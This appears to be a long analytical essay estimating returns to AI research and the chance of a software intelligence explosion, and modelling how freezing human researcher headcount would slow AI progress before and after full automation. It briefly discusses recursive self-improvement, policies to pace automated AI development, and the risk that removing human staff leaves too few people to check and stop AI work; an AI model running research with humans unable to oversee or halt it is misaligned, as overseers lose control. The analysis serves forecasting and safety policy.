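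The reduction for experiment compute looks too small given their own model, which weights labour and compute equally. If the number of useful experiments had grown as fast as the number of researchers, compute would have supplied half the growth in research input, so the reduction should be a half and the final figure 0.8. A reduction of a quarter is right if useful experiments grew only a third as fast as researchers. Their point about the largest experiments could justify that assumption, but they give no figures for it.

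They also estimate r_cog without treating a smarter AI as equivalent to extra copies. Gains in training efficiency only partly reduce the cost of running a model, which lowers the estimate from 1.4 to about 1. Other ways to reduce running costs, such as distilling a large model into a small one or reusing stored results, raise it to between 1 and 2. They conclude that r_cog is fairly likely to exceed 1 even on this narrow measure, but they leave out the three downward adjustments from the main chain. Including them would lower the range to about 0.3 to 0.6. The case for an r_cog above 1 therefore depends heavily on how much extra labour a more capable AI is worth.

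### What author counts leave out

Anson Ho, a co-author of the 2024 study, has since become one of its critics. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, he and Parker Whitfill extended the method to language models, using published papers to measure research input. Tadepalli lists their results as 1.89 for language models (interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (interval 0.73 to 2.09). Ho and Whitfill argue against taking the figure for language models at face value, although read that way it is the best evidence so far for an explosion.

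Their first concern is that ideas cross between fields. Language models use "residual connections", which pass information around parts of a network and owe much to work in computer vision. Counting only papers on language misses the people who did that work, but adding every paper on computer vision would bring in thousands that have nothing to do with language models. Counting only the staff of AI companies also misses contributors, since companies build on academic research.

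Chan and colleagues point out that leaving part of the workforce out of the count distorts r unless that part grew at the same rate as the rest. Ho and Whitfill expect that academic research grew more slowly than the companies. If so, including academics would lower the measured growth in research input and raise the estimate of r above the one based on company data. Narrow author counts in a new field also tend to make r look too low, because they start from a low base and grow faster than a broader count would.

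Their other concern is compute, which grew alongside headcount. To allow for it, Ho and Whitfill used figures for OpenAI from late 2022 onwards. The company's staff grew at a continuous rate of 0.85 a year (about 2.3-fold), its spending on compute at 1.3 (3.7-fold), and the efficiency of language-model training at 1.1 (threefold). They gave compute a weight of two thirds, based on its share of research spending. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, which makes the share 59%, and a broader calculation that counts only research staff but includes their shares in the company gives about 75%. The estimate is then

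r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This return assumes that labour and compute grow together. If compute stays fixed, only labour contributes, and it has a third of the weight, so r_cog is about 0.3. Dividing the estimates based on paper counts by three in the same way gives about 0.6 for language models and 0.4 for computer vision. With compute fixed, none of these estimates supports an explosion from software alone.

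The weight of two thirds assumes that a company's spending on each input reflects how much that input contributes. This holds in a competitive market in equilibrium, which is a poor description of AI research. Still, adjusting for compute is much better grounded than ignoring it, and any weight near a half would also reduce the estimates substantially.

Even this adjustment may be too small, because it accounts only for the number of experiments. Chan and colleagues are also concerned that larger scale made some discoveries worthwhile. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of compute but fairly small ones when it uses little. Chan and colleagues expect r to be lower with fixed compute than the historical data suggest.

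### The same inputs with faster progress

A co-author of the AI Futures Model made a similar calculation for OpenAI and got a much higher figure. The inputs were nearly identical, with headcount growing 2.3-fold a year and experiment compute 3.7-fold since January 2023. But the co-author's median estimate for algorithmic progress was tenfold a year rather than threefold, which gives an r of 1.76 if compute gets all the weight and 2.76 if labour does.

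These values are also returns to labour and compute together. The table shows the returns that remain when compute is fixed, using OpenAI's growth rates and different weights for labour.

| Weight of labour, α | r_cog if software improves threefold a year | r_cog if it improves tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (Ho and Whitfill) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1/2 (Davidson and Houlden) | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
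| 1 (experiments need no compute) | 1.3 | 2.8 |

r_cog exceeds 1 only if labour has a weight above about 0.83 with threefold progress, or 0.47 with tenfold progress. Two people who agree about OpenAI's staff and chips can therefore disagree about whether to expect an explosion just because they measure software progress differently.

The threefold figure comes mainly from data on models up to 2023 and covers only the main training run, so it excludes later improvements in how laboratories refine models after that run, including the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models. The tenfold figure comes from an index of many capability tests and measures how much less training compute newer models need to reach the same score. This estimate ranges from 8-fold to 30-fold a year depending on which models the calculation includes. Threefold is probably too low for recent years, but the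 range is too wide to establish tenfold.

Both progress figures describe the whole field, but the headcount is OpenAI's alone and includes people in sales and marketing. If OpenAI's research staff grew more slowly than the company as a whole, r would be even higher. The forecaster still didn't conclude that an explosion was likely, because the calculation treats all research labour as the same. A shortage of compute soon limits the gains from writing more code for experiments, but it may not limit the gains from choosing experiments better, and there is very little data on how skill at choosing them affects progress.

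### Counting better researchers as more researchers

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to account for the quality of research staff as well as their number. Greenblatt estimated that the staff working on language models had been roughly tripling each year, but that their average quality had been falling, so the useful workforce only doubled. Allowing for duplicated work reduced that growth to 1.6-fold a year. Compute for research grew fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3.5-fold.

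Greenblatt gave labour a weight of 0.6, reasoning that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly. After a reader corrected the algebra, these numbers gave an r of 1.5 and an r_cog of 0.9. If efficiency had improved fourfold a year instead, r_cog would have been almost exactly 1.

That calculation counts each doubling of training efficiency as one doubling of labour. Greenblatt then considered Davidson's view that it should count as two, because the laboratory also gets a more capable model, which doubles the result to 1.8. The chain that ends at 1.2 includes the same factor of 2, and in both cases it moves the estimate across the threshold. Greenblatt estimated a roughly 50% chance of a software explosion that adds at least five years' worth of algorithmic progress beyond the existing trend.

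If companies tripled their staff but only doubled their useful workforce because average quality fell, a raw headcount overstates how fast research input grew. Measured in equally good researchers, r would be about 1.6 times as high. Copies of an AI system are all equally good, so the higher figure would apply to them, at least until duplicated effort becomes a problem.

### Newer estimates, and three ways to count the workforce

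Tadepalli's October 2026 estimate measures the fall in the compute required to run AI at a fixed level of performance, which is closer to what the feedback loop depends on. The most direct evidence comes from the prices of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on a test of graduate-level science questions. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, these prices imply a 3.2-fold gain each year. Because that figure covers few models and a short period, Tadepalli averages it with three estimates of training efficiency and gets about 2.5-fold, a continuous rate of 0.92.

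Staff at the leading laboratories grew at a rate of 0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of staff gives an r for efficiency of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The calculation leaves out experiment compute and uses the same simple division that overstated r almost threefold for Stockfish.

Tadepalli's other condition is that AI takes over research tasks fast enough. In METR's data, the length of task AI can complete has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still required people. Software accounts for a little under half of this progress, and that share alone is more than three times as fast as an explosion requires. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations, which vary all the inputs. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because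 the simulations reflect only how widely the published estimates differ.

Almost half of the uncertainty about the outcome comes from the rate of efficiency progress. One of Tadepalli's four sources counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, which amount to about 9% a year. If these improvements were the only ones available when hardware stops growing, r would be about 0.1.

The choice of workforce matters nearly as much. Tadepalli reports several growth rates for research input but bases the main estimate on growth in laboratory staff. The table divides the same efficiency progress by each of three growth rates.

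| Research input | Growth rate per year | r for efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff and experiment compute together | 1.15 | 0.8 |
| Staff at the leading laboratories | 0.86 | 1.1 |
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 0.21 | 4.4 |

The last row's apparently overwhelming support for an explosion probably comes from attributing to a slowly growing profession what a few fast-growing companies did with a great many new chips. The first row has the opposite weakness, because it treats the leading companies as if they learned nothing from anyone else. The right count lies somewhere between, and the data can't determine where. Erdil and colleagues observe that the natural remedy would be to choose the measure of input that best explains the output, but that in many fields no measure explains it better than assuming that research input has no effect.

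Newer data may make the problem worse. Tadepalli assumes that AI supplied little of the research labour in the years behind the estimate, so headcount can measure all of it. Suppose AI tools had doubled what each researcher could do over three years. Labour would have grown at a rate of 1.09 a year, and r would be 0.84 instead of 1.07. From now on, anyone who divides software progress by headcount will credit people with work that AI did and overestimate r.

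### Whether any number of people equals a better researcher

Even an accurate estimate of r for human researchers might not apply to AI. Chan and colleagues note that the evidence for these growth models comes from economies growing by a few percent a year, far more slowly than in an intelligence explosion. The models would also have to describe AI researchers, which are unlike any researchers in the data.

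Tadepalli's comparison between Alec Radford and a crowd of first-year students concerned differences among people. Critics of Davidson and Houlden have extended the objection to AI that surpasses everyone. A few months into an explosion, they argue, the best AI researchers might make advances in a month that no number of people working in parallel could make. A person who had read and understood the whole internet would see connections that no team of specialists would notice. Improvements that are almost impossible for human researchers might be easy for such a system. If so, little about its progress could be inferred from how quickly ideas became harder to find in the past.

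Davidson agrees that most of the progress in an explosion would probably come from more capable AI rather than more copies, but replies that the model needs only a comparison between researchers of nearly equal ability. Suppose that raising everyone's productivity by one standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ) is as useful as tripling the number of researchers, and that either change makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If each further step in ability brings the same gain, the model can extend the comparison to higher levels of ability without an estimate of how many ordinary researchers equal a genius.

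On those numbers, a researcher who makes progress ten times as fast as the average is nearly six steps above it. In the model, this person counts as about 500 average researchers, although Davidson accepts that in reality there might be no number of average researchers who could match that speed. Extra copies also remain useful in the model however many there are, which is equally unrealistic. Davidson hopes the two errors roughly cancel, because the huge numbers of "copies" in the equations mostly represent greater ability.

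This answers the objection that the conversion makes no sense, but the size of each step is still a guess. Davidson's median values imply that training an AI with ten times the effective compute makes research four times as fast. Davidson got only 2.2 times when recalculating this from AI 2027's survey of researchers and Greenblatt's estimate of the compute that separates weaker experts from stronger ones. With p at 0.3, a factor of 2.2 makes a doubling of training efficiency worth only about 1.1 doublings of labour instead of 2, and the chain of adjustments would then end at about 0.7.

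The steps could also become larger above the human range. Critics argue that a system of unmatched ability would find ideas nobody else can see. If they are right, estimates of r from human data are too low for AI, and additional people would contribute even less alongside such a system than the models imply. Davidson suggests a partial test using the best human researchers, who also have few rivals for the ideas within their reach. If their advantage over the next best is unusually large, the returns to ability probably keep rising beyond the human range.

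## What a freeze on human headcount would change

If AI companies kept their researchers but stopped adding more, software progress would slow by an amount that depends mainly on how much of the research AI does by then. The arithmetic below uses the equations to illustrate this and is not a forecast. It takes λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 from Forethought's median simulation and assumes the whole field grows at OpenAI's recent rates, which are 2.3-fold a year for headcount and 3.7-fold for experiment compute.

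With these inputs, software grows at a continuous rate of 2.57 a year, doubling about every 3.2 months. That is close to the three months Davidson and Houlden assume but faster than most direct measurements, so the percentage changes are more informative than the rates.

| Stage | Change | Effect on the growth rate of software |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | Freeze headcount | Falls from 2.57 to 2.13 after one year, 1.78 after three, and 1.57 in the long run |
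| Before automation | Freeze compute | Falls to 1.91 after one year, 1.41 after three, and 1.00 in the long run |
| Before automation | Freeze both | Falls to 1.56 after one year, 0.88 after three, and towards zero in the long run |
| Before automation | Halve headcount | 19% lower at once |
| AI does 90% of tasks | Halve headcount; tasks can compensate for one another (elasticity 1) | 2% lower at once |
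| AI does 90% of tasks | Halve headcount; tasks cannot compensate (elasticity 0) | 19% lower at once |
| Full automation, with AI labour 900 times human labour | Remove every human researcher | 0.03% lower at once |
| Full automation | Halve the AI workforce | 19% lower at once |

### Why a freeze acts slowly

A freeze doesn't change the pace of research on the first day, because the same people are working with the same chips. It only removes people who would have arrived later. At 2.3-fold annual growth, the workforce would have doubled in ten months, so ten months into a freeze the field has half the researchers it would otherwise have had. The growth rate takes about 15 months to fall halfway to its eventual level.

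Two other things soften the effect of the freeze. Compute keeps growing, and in these equations that alone sustains 61% of the original growth rate. Software also advances more slowly, so the next improvements are easier to find than they would have been without the freeze. After a year, the smaller workforce by itself would lower the growth rate by 22%, but these easier improvements reduce the fall to 17%.

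The cumulative loss from freezing headcount is equivalent to a software delay of about five weeks after one year and seven months after three years. Freezing compute as well increases the delay after three years to 16 months.

If companies instead dismissed half of their researchers and then resumed hiring at the old percentage rate, progress would immediately slow by 19% and then gradually return to its former rate, leaving software permanently about four months behind. Under a freeze, the delay starts at zero and grows for as long as the freeze lasts. A freeze is also easy to undo. If companies ended a three-year freeze by hiring everyone they would have hired without it, software would make up half of the delay in about a year.

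The number of hires a freeze prevents probably overstates the loss. Greenblatt estimated that average quality falls as companies hire. If so, the people a freeze keeps out would be less productive, on average, than those already there. Companies could also keep hiring better people to replace those who leave.

### When AI does most of the work

Once AI does 90% of research tasks, the effect of losing human researchers depends almost entirely on whether AI can make up for them. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, human work has a tenth of its original weight, so the exponent on headcount falls from 0.3 to 0.03 and halving the staff slows progress by 2%. If the elasticity is zero, halving the staff halves the work done on every task that only people can do, and progress slows by 19%, as much as it would have before automation began.

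The intermediate cases are closer to the larger figure than one might expect. At an elasticity of 0.5, the value Benjamin Jones proposes for most fields, halving the staff slows progress by 12% if AI supplies 100 times as much labour as the staff. The loss rises to 18% if AI supplies 900 times as much, because AI labour is then so abundant that human work is nearly the only constraint. With an elasticity below 1, better AI at a fixed level of automation therefore makes a cut in headcount more damaging.

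A freeze at this stage again takes effect more slowly than a cut. After a year without hiring, progress would be about 2% slower with an elasticity of 1 and 22% slower with an elasticity of zero, for a given level of software. METR's model, which is built on the strict view, assumes that headcount doubles every year until 2029. If headcount had stayed at its January 2026 level, research output in 2029 would be about 35% lower at the middle of the model's range, for the same software, compute and degree of automation. That loss is substantial but small compared with the increase of 300 times or more that the model projects by 2035.

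### After the handover

Full automation removes this disagreement because no task still requires people. If AI labour is 900 times human labour and the two are interchangeable, removing every human researcher then lowers the growth rate by only 0.03%.

Halving the AI workforce at the same stage would slow progress by 19%, as much as halving the human workforce would have before automation. Labour matters as much as before, but a limit on human headcount no longer restricts much of it. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory will grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, most of them AI systems. A company could expand this way while complying with a freeze on human hiring.

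The 0.03% figure covers only the research that people contribute. If some of them also check the AI's work and have the authority to stop it, dismissing them could speed up progress, and a freeze could leave too few people to do the checking.

### Slower companies and faster ones

No company has ever had a workforce like the one in these calculations. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) therefore estimate the gain from having far more labour by considering how much worse today's companies would do with less. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total computing power, measured in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

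| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work on AI research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier AI company | Like today's frontier companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

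The different lengths of time represent different speeds of thought. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person does 50 years of thinking in one calendar year, so AutomatedCorp represents a company with 200,000 AI researchers who think at that speed. SlowCorp represents a company with a fifth of the normal number of employees, none above the median, who think at one-fiftieth of the normal speed.

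Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves, which would make it at least 10 times as productive. AutomatedCorp has a similar speed advantage over NormalCorp and a larger headcount advantage, so it should be at least 10 times as productive as NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is about 20 times.

The law of motion gives similar numbers. If extra speed is raised to the power α (0.5) and extra people to the power p (0.3), as in Davidson and Houlden's estimate of the first-day jump, NormalCorp is 50^0.5 × 5^0.3, or about 11 times as fast as SlowCorp. AutomatedCorp is 50^0.5 × 50^0.3, or about 23 times as fast as NormalCorp. Neither figure includes the difference in quality. The match only weakly supports either method, since the exponents are partly guesses too.

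### Why the two steps should be similar

The argument rests on symmetry. Many people think SlowCorp would do very badly but doubt that AutomatedCorp would do much better than a normal company. To hold both beliefs, they need to explain why extra labour stops being useful at about the level that human researchers happen to supply.

Greenblatt and Lifland make the point with aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and whose best AI researchers are only as good as our median ones. If the aliens had as much computing power as we do, their step from ordinary to automated research would resemble our step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, which we know is large. Without specific knowledge of where human researchers stand on the scale of speed and skill, we should expect our own step to automated research to be about as large as theirs.

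Greenblatt and Lifland point out that the reasoning also works in reverse. Someone who thinks SlowCorp would make nearly as much progress as NormalCorp should expect only a modest gain from automation.

The comparison allows for some diminishing returns to headcount. NormalCorp has 5 times as many employees as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many as NormalCorp. These two increases are about equally valuable if the exponent on headcount is 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second, since 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both a little over 3.

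### Reasons the steps might differ

The most serious objection is that if companies already buy researchers and chips in roughly the best proportions, losing labour could slow research much more than gaining labour would speed it up. Similarly, a farmer with 100 times less water harvests far less wheat, but 100 times more water on the same land hardly helps. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights on labour and compute, cutting labour to a tenth makes research 2.8 times slower, while ten times the labour makes it only 1.4 times faster. With an elasticity of 1, the slowdown and the speedup are both a factor of 2.

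Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much. The compute available for machine-learning research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, and progress did not stall for lack of people. They also note that companies cannot pay for much faster or much better employees, so there is no reason to think today's supply of labour is the natural maximum.

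In the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, one reader objected that the relevant input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, which did not grow ten-million-fold because the models grew along with the supply of chips. Another commenter replied that AI researchers could run many more relevant experiments by working on smaller models. They would perhaps give up about a thousandfold in training compute, which the commenter equated with a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The first reader agreed that this strategy was plausible but doubted that researchers could have invented reasoning models or tool use by experimenting on systems as weak as GPT-2.

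Another participant quoted the AI researcher Sholto Douglas as saying that changes which help at small scales can hurt at larger ones. Some discoveries do seem to transfer, since inventions such as the transformer are still in use, but others probably don't. The multiplier of 20 depends heavily on the proportion that transfer.

Another objection is that companies adapt their methods to the resources they have. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, and nobody today would know how to use so many. A commenter pointed out that a field that had always had few researchers and plenty of chips would have developed other methods, with much more automatic testing and training runs that finish in a day. SlowCorp would still be slower in that world, but the commenter could not guess by how much. Part of the tenfold penalty therefore comes from putting an unusual company into an industry built for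 normal ones. AutomatedCorp gets no corresponding benefit, so assuming that its gain mirrors SlowCorp's loss overstates the gain. However, AutomatedCorp does have plenty of time to adapt.

Intuitions about a single week may also mislead people, because starting a project takes days and large training runs take longer than a week however many chips are available. One commenter proposed a SlowCorp that has 200,000 chips running for 50 years and staff who work one four-hour session a year. The commenter thought this company would do much better than the original, even though its employees do about as much thinking. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore such hardware delays, and suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks if start-up time seems important. They still expect that cutting the time from a year to a week would hurt progress more than extending it from a year to 50 years would help.

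The differences in staff ability are also asymmetrical. SlowCorp loses its best people, while AutomatedCorp keeps its best and brings everyone else up to their level. If a handful of exceptional researchers produce most of the important ideas, SlowCorp's loss matters more than AutomatedCorp's gain. A truly symmetrical AutomatedCorp would need some researchers better than any human, but Greenblatt and Lifland left them out to keep the comparison easy to imagine.

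Commenters also worried that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Someone replied with a calculation that even with an exponent of 0.4 on headcount, 50 times as many workers would be equivalent to a fivefold increase in speed, on top of each worker's existing 50-fold speedup.

Together, these objections justify a guess below 20 but not the assumption that the gain is close to zero, which would require each objection to be severe at exactly the present level of labour. Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge that experiments varying the amount of labour on a research team could settle the matter better than intuition.

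### What the comparison implies about people

It follows from SlowCorp that human researchers are valuable now, but not that they will stay valuable. If a smaller and slower staff would do much less, then thinking is an important input today, and a company that suddenly had 2,500 times as much of it would speed up a great deal.

The second half doesn't follow, because the comparison is about the total amount of thinking, whoever does it. AutomatedCorp's 200,000 researchers, each 50 times as fast as a person, supply as much labour as ten million people. Adding NormalCorp's staff of 4,000 would raise that total by 0.04% and the pace of progress by about 0.01%. A stronger case for a large gain from AI labour makes a company want to run more of it, which shrinks the human share.

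Anyone arguing that people remain valuable would have to show that people do something AI researchers can't. AutomatedCorp can't be used to answer that question, because its AI researchers match the best humans by definition. Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that companies have overcome the tendency of AI copies to think alike. That tendency is one of the better reasons to expect humans to keep contributing.

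### One laboratory and the whole field

The calculations so far apply to a freeze across the whole field. A single laboratory that stopped hiring would slow itself, but the people it turned away could work for a competitor. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes researchers constantly moving between laboratories. If every rejected candidate joined another company that did equally useful research, the field's total headcount would be unchanged and its progress would hardly slow.

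Suppose a laboratory with a fifth of the field's researchers froze hiring for a year while the others grew 2.3-fold, and none of the people it would have hired found research jobs elsewhere. The field would have 11% fewer researchers than without the freeze, and its progress would be about 3.5% slower. Even this estimate assumes that each missing researcher would have added something new instead of repeating other people's work.

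The laboratory would lose more than the field would, but less than its falling share of researchers suggests, since it could still use ideas published elsewhere. Its greatest problem might be keeping the people it has. Axios notes that research programmes depend on trust and institutional knowledge, so a company could hold its headcount constant and still lose much of its capacity if newcomers replaced experienced people who left.

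### A freeze before the handover

If human researchers mainly determine when full automation begins, the most useful measure of a freeze is how far it postpones that date. The delay can be estimated by assuming, as METR's model does, that automation depends on computing power multiplied by software efficiency. This estimate leaves out the help AI gives before full automation, which would shorten the delay unless people remain a strict bottleneck.

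Freezing the whole field's headcount today delays the handover by about four weeks if it would otherwise come in one year, three months if in two years, and six months if in three. The delays are short because compute keeps growing, and more chips bring the threshold closer even without better software. Freezing compute instead, while headcount keeps growing, extends a three-year wait to about eight years.

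IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank) notes in a 2026 policy report that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. On that schedule, a headcount freeze beginning at the end of 2026 would delay full automation by a few weeks to a few months.

A freeze would give a government more time to prepare before the handover, but some of that gain would be lost because it would have less time to react afterward. In the three-year example, the handover happens six months later, with about 1.9 times as many chips and with software that is less advanced by the same factor. These two differences cancel, so the AI workforce is the same size, but there are more chips for experiments and more easy improvements left to find. In these equations, software progress after the handover therefore starts about 43% faster than it would have without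 the freeze.

A freeze that starts after the handover has no such effects, because the handover can no longer be delayed and the pace no longer depends measurably on the number of people. A policy to slow the pace at that stage would have to limit the AI workforce or the chips available for experiments. Even those limits would need to be strict, because with p at 0.3, halving the pace takes a tenfold cut in AI labour.

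### Headcount limits as a way to slow AI

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. It does not propose a limit on staff. It describes each company as under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which suggests that a voluntary freeze at one company is unlikely.

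IFP's version of pacing comes closer to a policy on people. It would set thresholds for the kinds of automated research that pose severe risks, and encourage any company that crossed one to move compute and talent to safety work or to practical applications of existing AI. This would target the most dangerous projects, whereas a headcount freeze would apply equally to every project. IFP is also wary of slowing AI in general because benefits might be lost, and its proposal could allow progress much faster than today's.

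The best argument for a freeze is that even a modest delay could be useful. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that safety research needs time at each stage of AI development, including when AI systems do most of it. The essay also argues that human alignment researchers are too scarce and slow for the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A freeze on all hiring would keep them scarce, so a policy aimed at safety would need to exempt them. Companies would then have a reason to label as much work as possible "safety research".

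A freeze would also encourage companies to spend on machines instead of people. Based on Ho and Whitfill's description of OpenAI's 2024 spending, a year of normal growth would add about $900 million to salaries. Spending that money on chips for experiments would give the company about a quarter more compute than planned, which would recover roughly a quarter of the progress lost to the freeze. Spending it on automation could recover more, and would make human headcount stop mattering sooner.

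People can also leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, urged employees who put safety first to leave those companies and join the effort to make the future safer. Anyone who left and kept improving AI elsewhere would still count towards the field's headcount. Before automation, departures from the field would slow progress at once, as any cut in headcount does. If a tenth of the field's researchers left and nobody replaced them, progress would slow by about 3%. If a quarter left, it would slow by about 8%.

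Those figures treat all researchers as equally good, but an average researcher can't replace an exceptional one. Losing a few people who choose a laboratory's research directions might therefore slow it more than the equations imply. But if most of the people who leave work on safety, capabilities research could continue at nearly the same pace with less safety research alongside it.

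## How much of AI research people still do

If AI does 90% of research tasks, halving the human staff slows progress by either 2% or 19%, depending on how well AI can make up for the missing people. Both figures assume a value for f, the automated share of tasks, which nobody has measured. Companies instead publish related percentages, and the most detailed come from Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

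To judge how much AI research people still do, outsiders depend on what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls this information patchy. The report quotes OpenAI's goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, but that goal doesn't show how much research AI does there today.

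### Code written, work led and tasks automated

Anthropic reported in its October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This measures who wrote the code, which can differ from who decided what to build. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The users came from many occupations, so AI researchers may delegate more or less than the typical user.

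*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may be generous to Claude. Anthropic reports that METR tested a related ability, estimating how long tasks take, and found that Claude's estimates correlated with developers' actual times. This shows that Claude can tell long tasks from short ones, but its estimates could still be too high or too low on average. Judging who led a project is also harder than judging how long it took.

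Neither percentage measures f, because f covers every research task. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding. If Claude now writes 90% of the code, it has taken over at most 45% of their former work, and less if they still check what it writes.

The share of work that Claude leads can be higher or lower than f. If staff complete 100 projects as before and Claude adds 35 that nobody would otherwise have attempted, Claude leads 26% of the total without having replaced anyone. Such extra work is common, as respondents to an Anthropic staff survey published in December 2025 said that 27% of their work with Claude would not have been done without it. But if Claude also does most of the labour on projects that people lead, f is above 26%. Employees in the same survey used Claude in 60% of their work, yet most said they could fully delegate no more than 20%.

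Measuring f would require a list of research tasks. Epoch AI has proposed one modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation involves, but notes that someone would still have to test AI on every task. The list may also keep growing. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which researchers repeatedly find that progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. If AI does 80 of 100 original tasks and 20 new tasks appear that only people can do, f falls from 80% to 67%.

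Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may come close to full automation by the end of that year. Such dates depend heavily on the assumed curve. If February's figure was 1%, a straight line through the February and August figures reaches half of the work in February 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two figures reaches half in October 2026 and 92% in February 2027.

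### From more code to faster progress

Anthropic's filing also reported that the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter of 2026 was over 45 times the 2024 level, but its models are not improving 45 times as fast. Kwa (2026) explains why in a note on an earlier figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

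Kwa assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and that AI helps with nothing else. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, a researcher who produces eight times as much code has 2.8 times the total output (the square root of 8). Research also needs compute, which coding assistants don't supply. Kwa therefore uses Greenblatt's estimate that the pace of research is proportional to the speed of labour raised to the power 0.55, which makes research 1.8 times as fast. The table applies the same exponent to Kwa's more cautious cases.

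| Assumption about the new code | Researcher's output multiplied by | Pace of research multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| As useful per line as the old code | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| AI speeds up important code less than minor code | 2.3 to 2.7 | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| The same, and AI uses 1.8 times as many lines for the same function | 1.8 to 2.1 | 1.4 to 1.5 |

Kwa's central estimate is that researchers produce about 2.5 times as much with AI as they would without it, although some colleagues at METR disagree. The true figure could be lower if people use AI to write programs that hardly help their research, or higher if AI also speeds up work other than coding.

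Forecasters differ widely on how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Greenblatt's exponent implies 3.5 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests about 5 times, and gives about 8 as the figure implied by the AI Futures Model. Anthropic has said that a doubling would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it observed, which the Redwood essay describes as very hard to believe. A 40-fold requirement would mean an exponent of only 0.19, so even a huge increase in labour would speed up progress only a little.

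The fourfold gain in that dispute is the median that Anthropic's staff reported in a March 2026 survey. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey, from Anthropic's February risk report, and concluded that it provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing. People also misjudge their own speed. Kwa recalls a METR trial in which open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

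The code figures do count against the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which coding and other research work must advance in fixed proportions. In that case, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of code, because researchers would have only twice as much time for everything else. Anthropic's contributors wrote eight times as much, so at least three quarters of it would have to be padding. Kwa infers that the elasticity of substitution is probably at least 0.5, well above the zero used in Kwa's own forecasting model. The estimate covers only substitution between coding and the same researchers' other work.

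### The acceleration METR measured

METR had better evidence when it estimated how much progress at Anthropic had sped up. From August to October 2026, its staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that, for tasks with clear specifications, recent progress was roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025.

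The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which agrees with Kwa's central estimate, though both figures rest partly on judgement.

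By Kwa's formula, 45 times as much code would make progress almost three times as fast. METR estimates a smaller speedup, which may mean that much of the newest code is less useful than older code or has not yet affected finished models.

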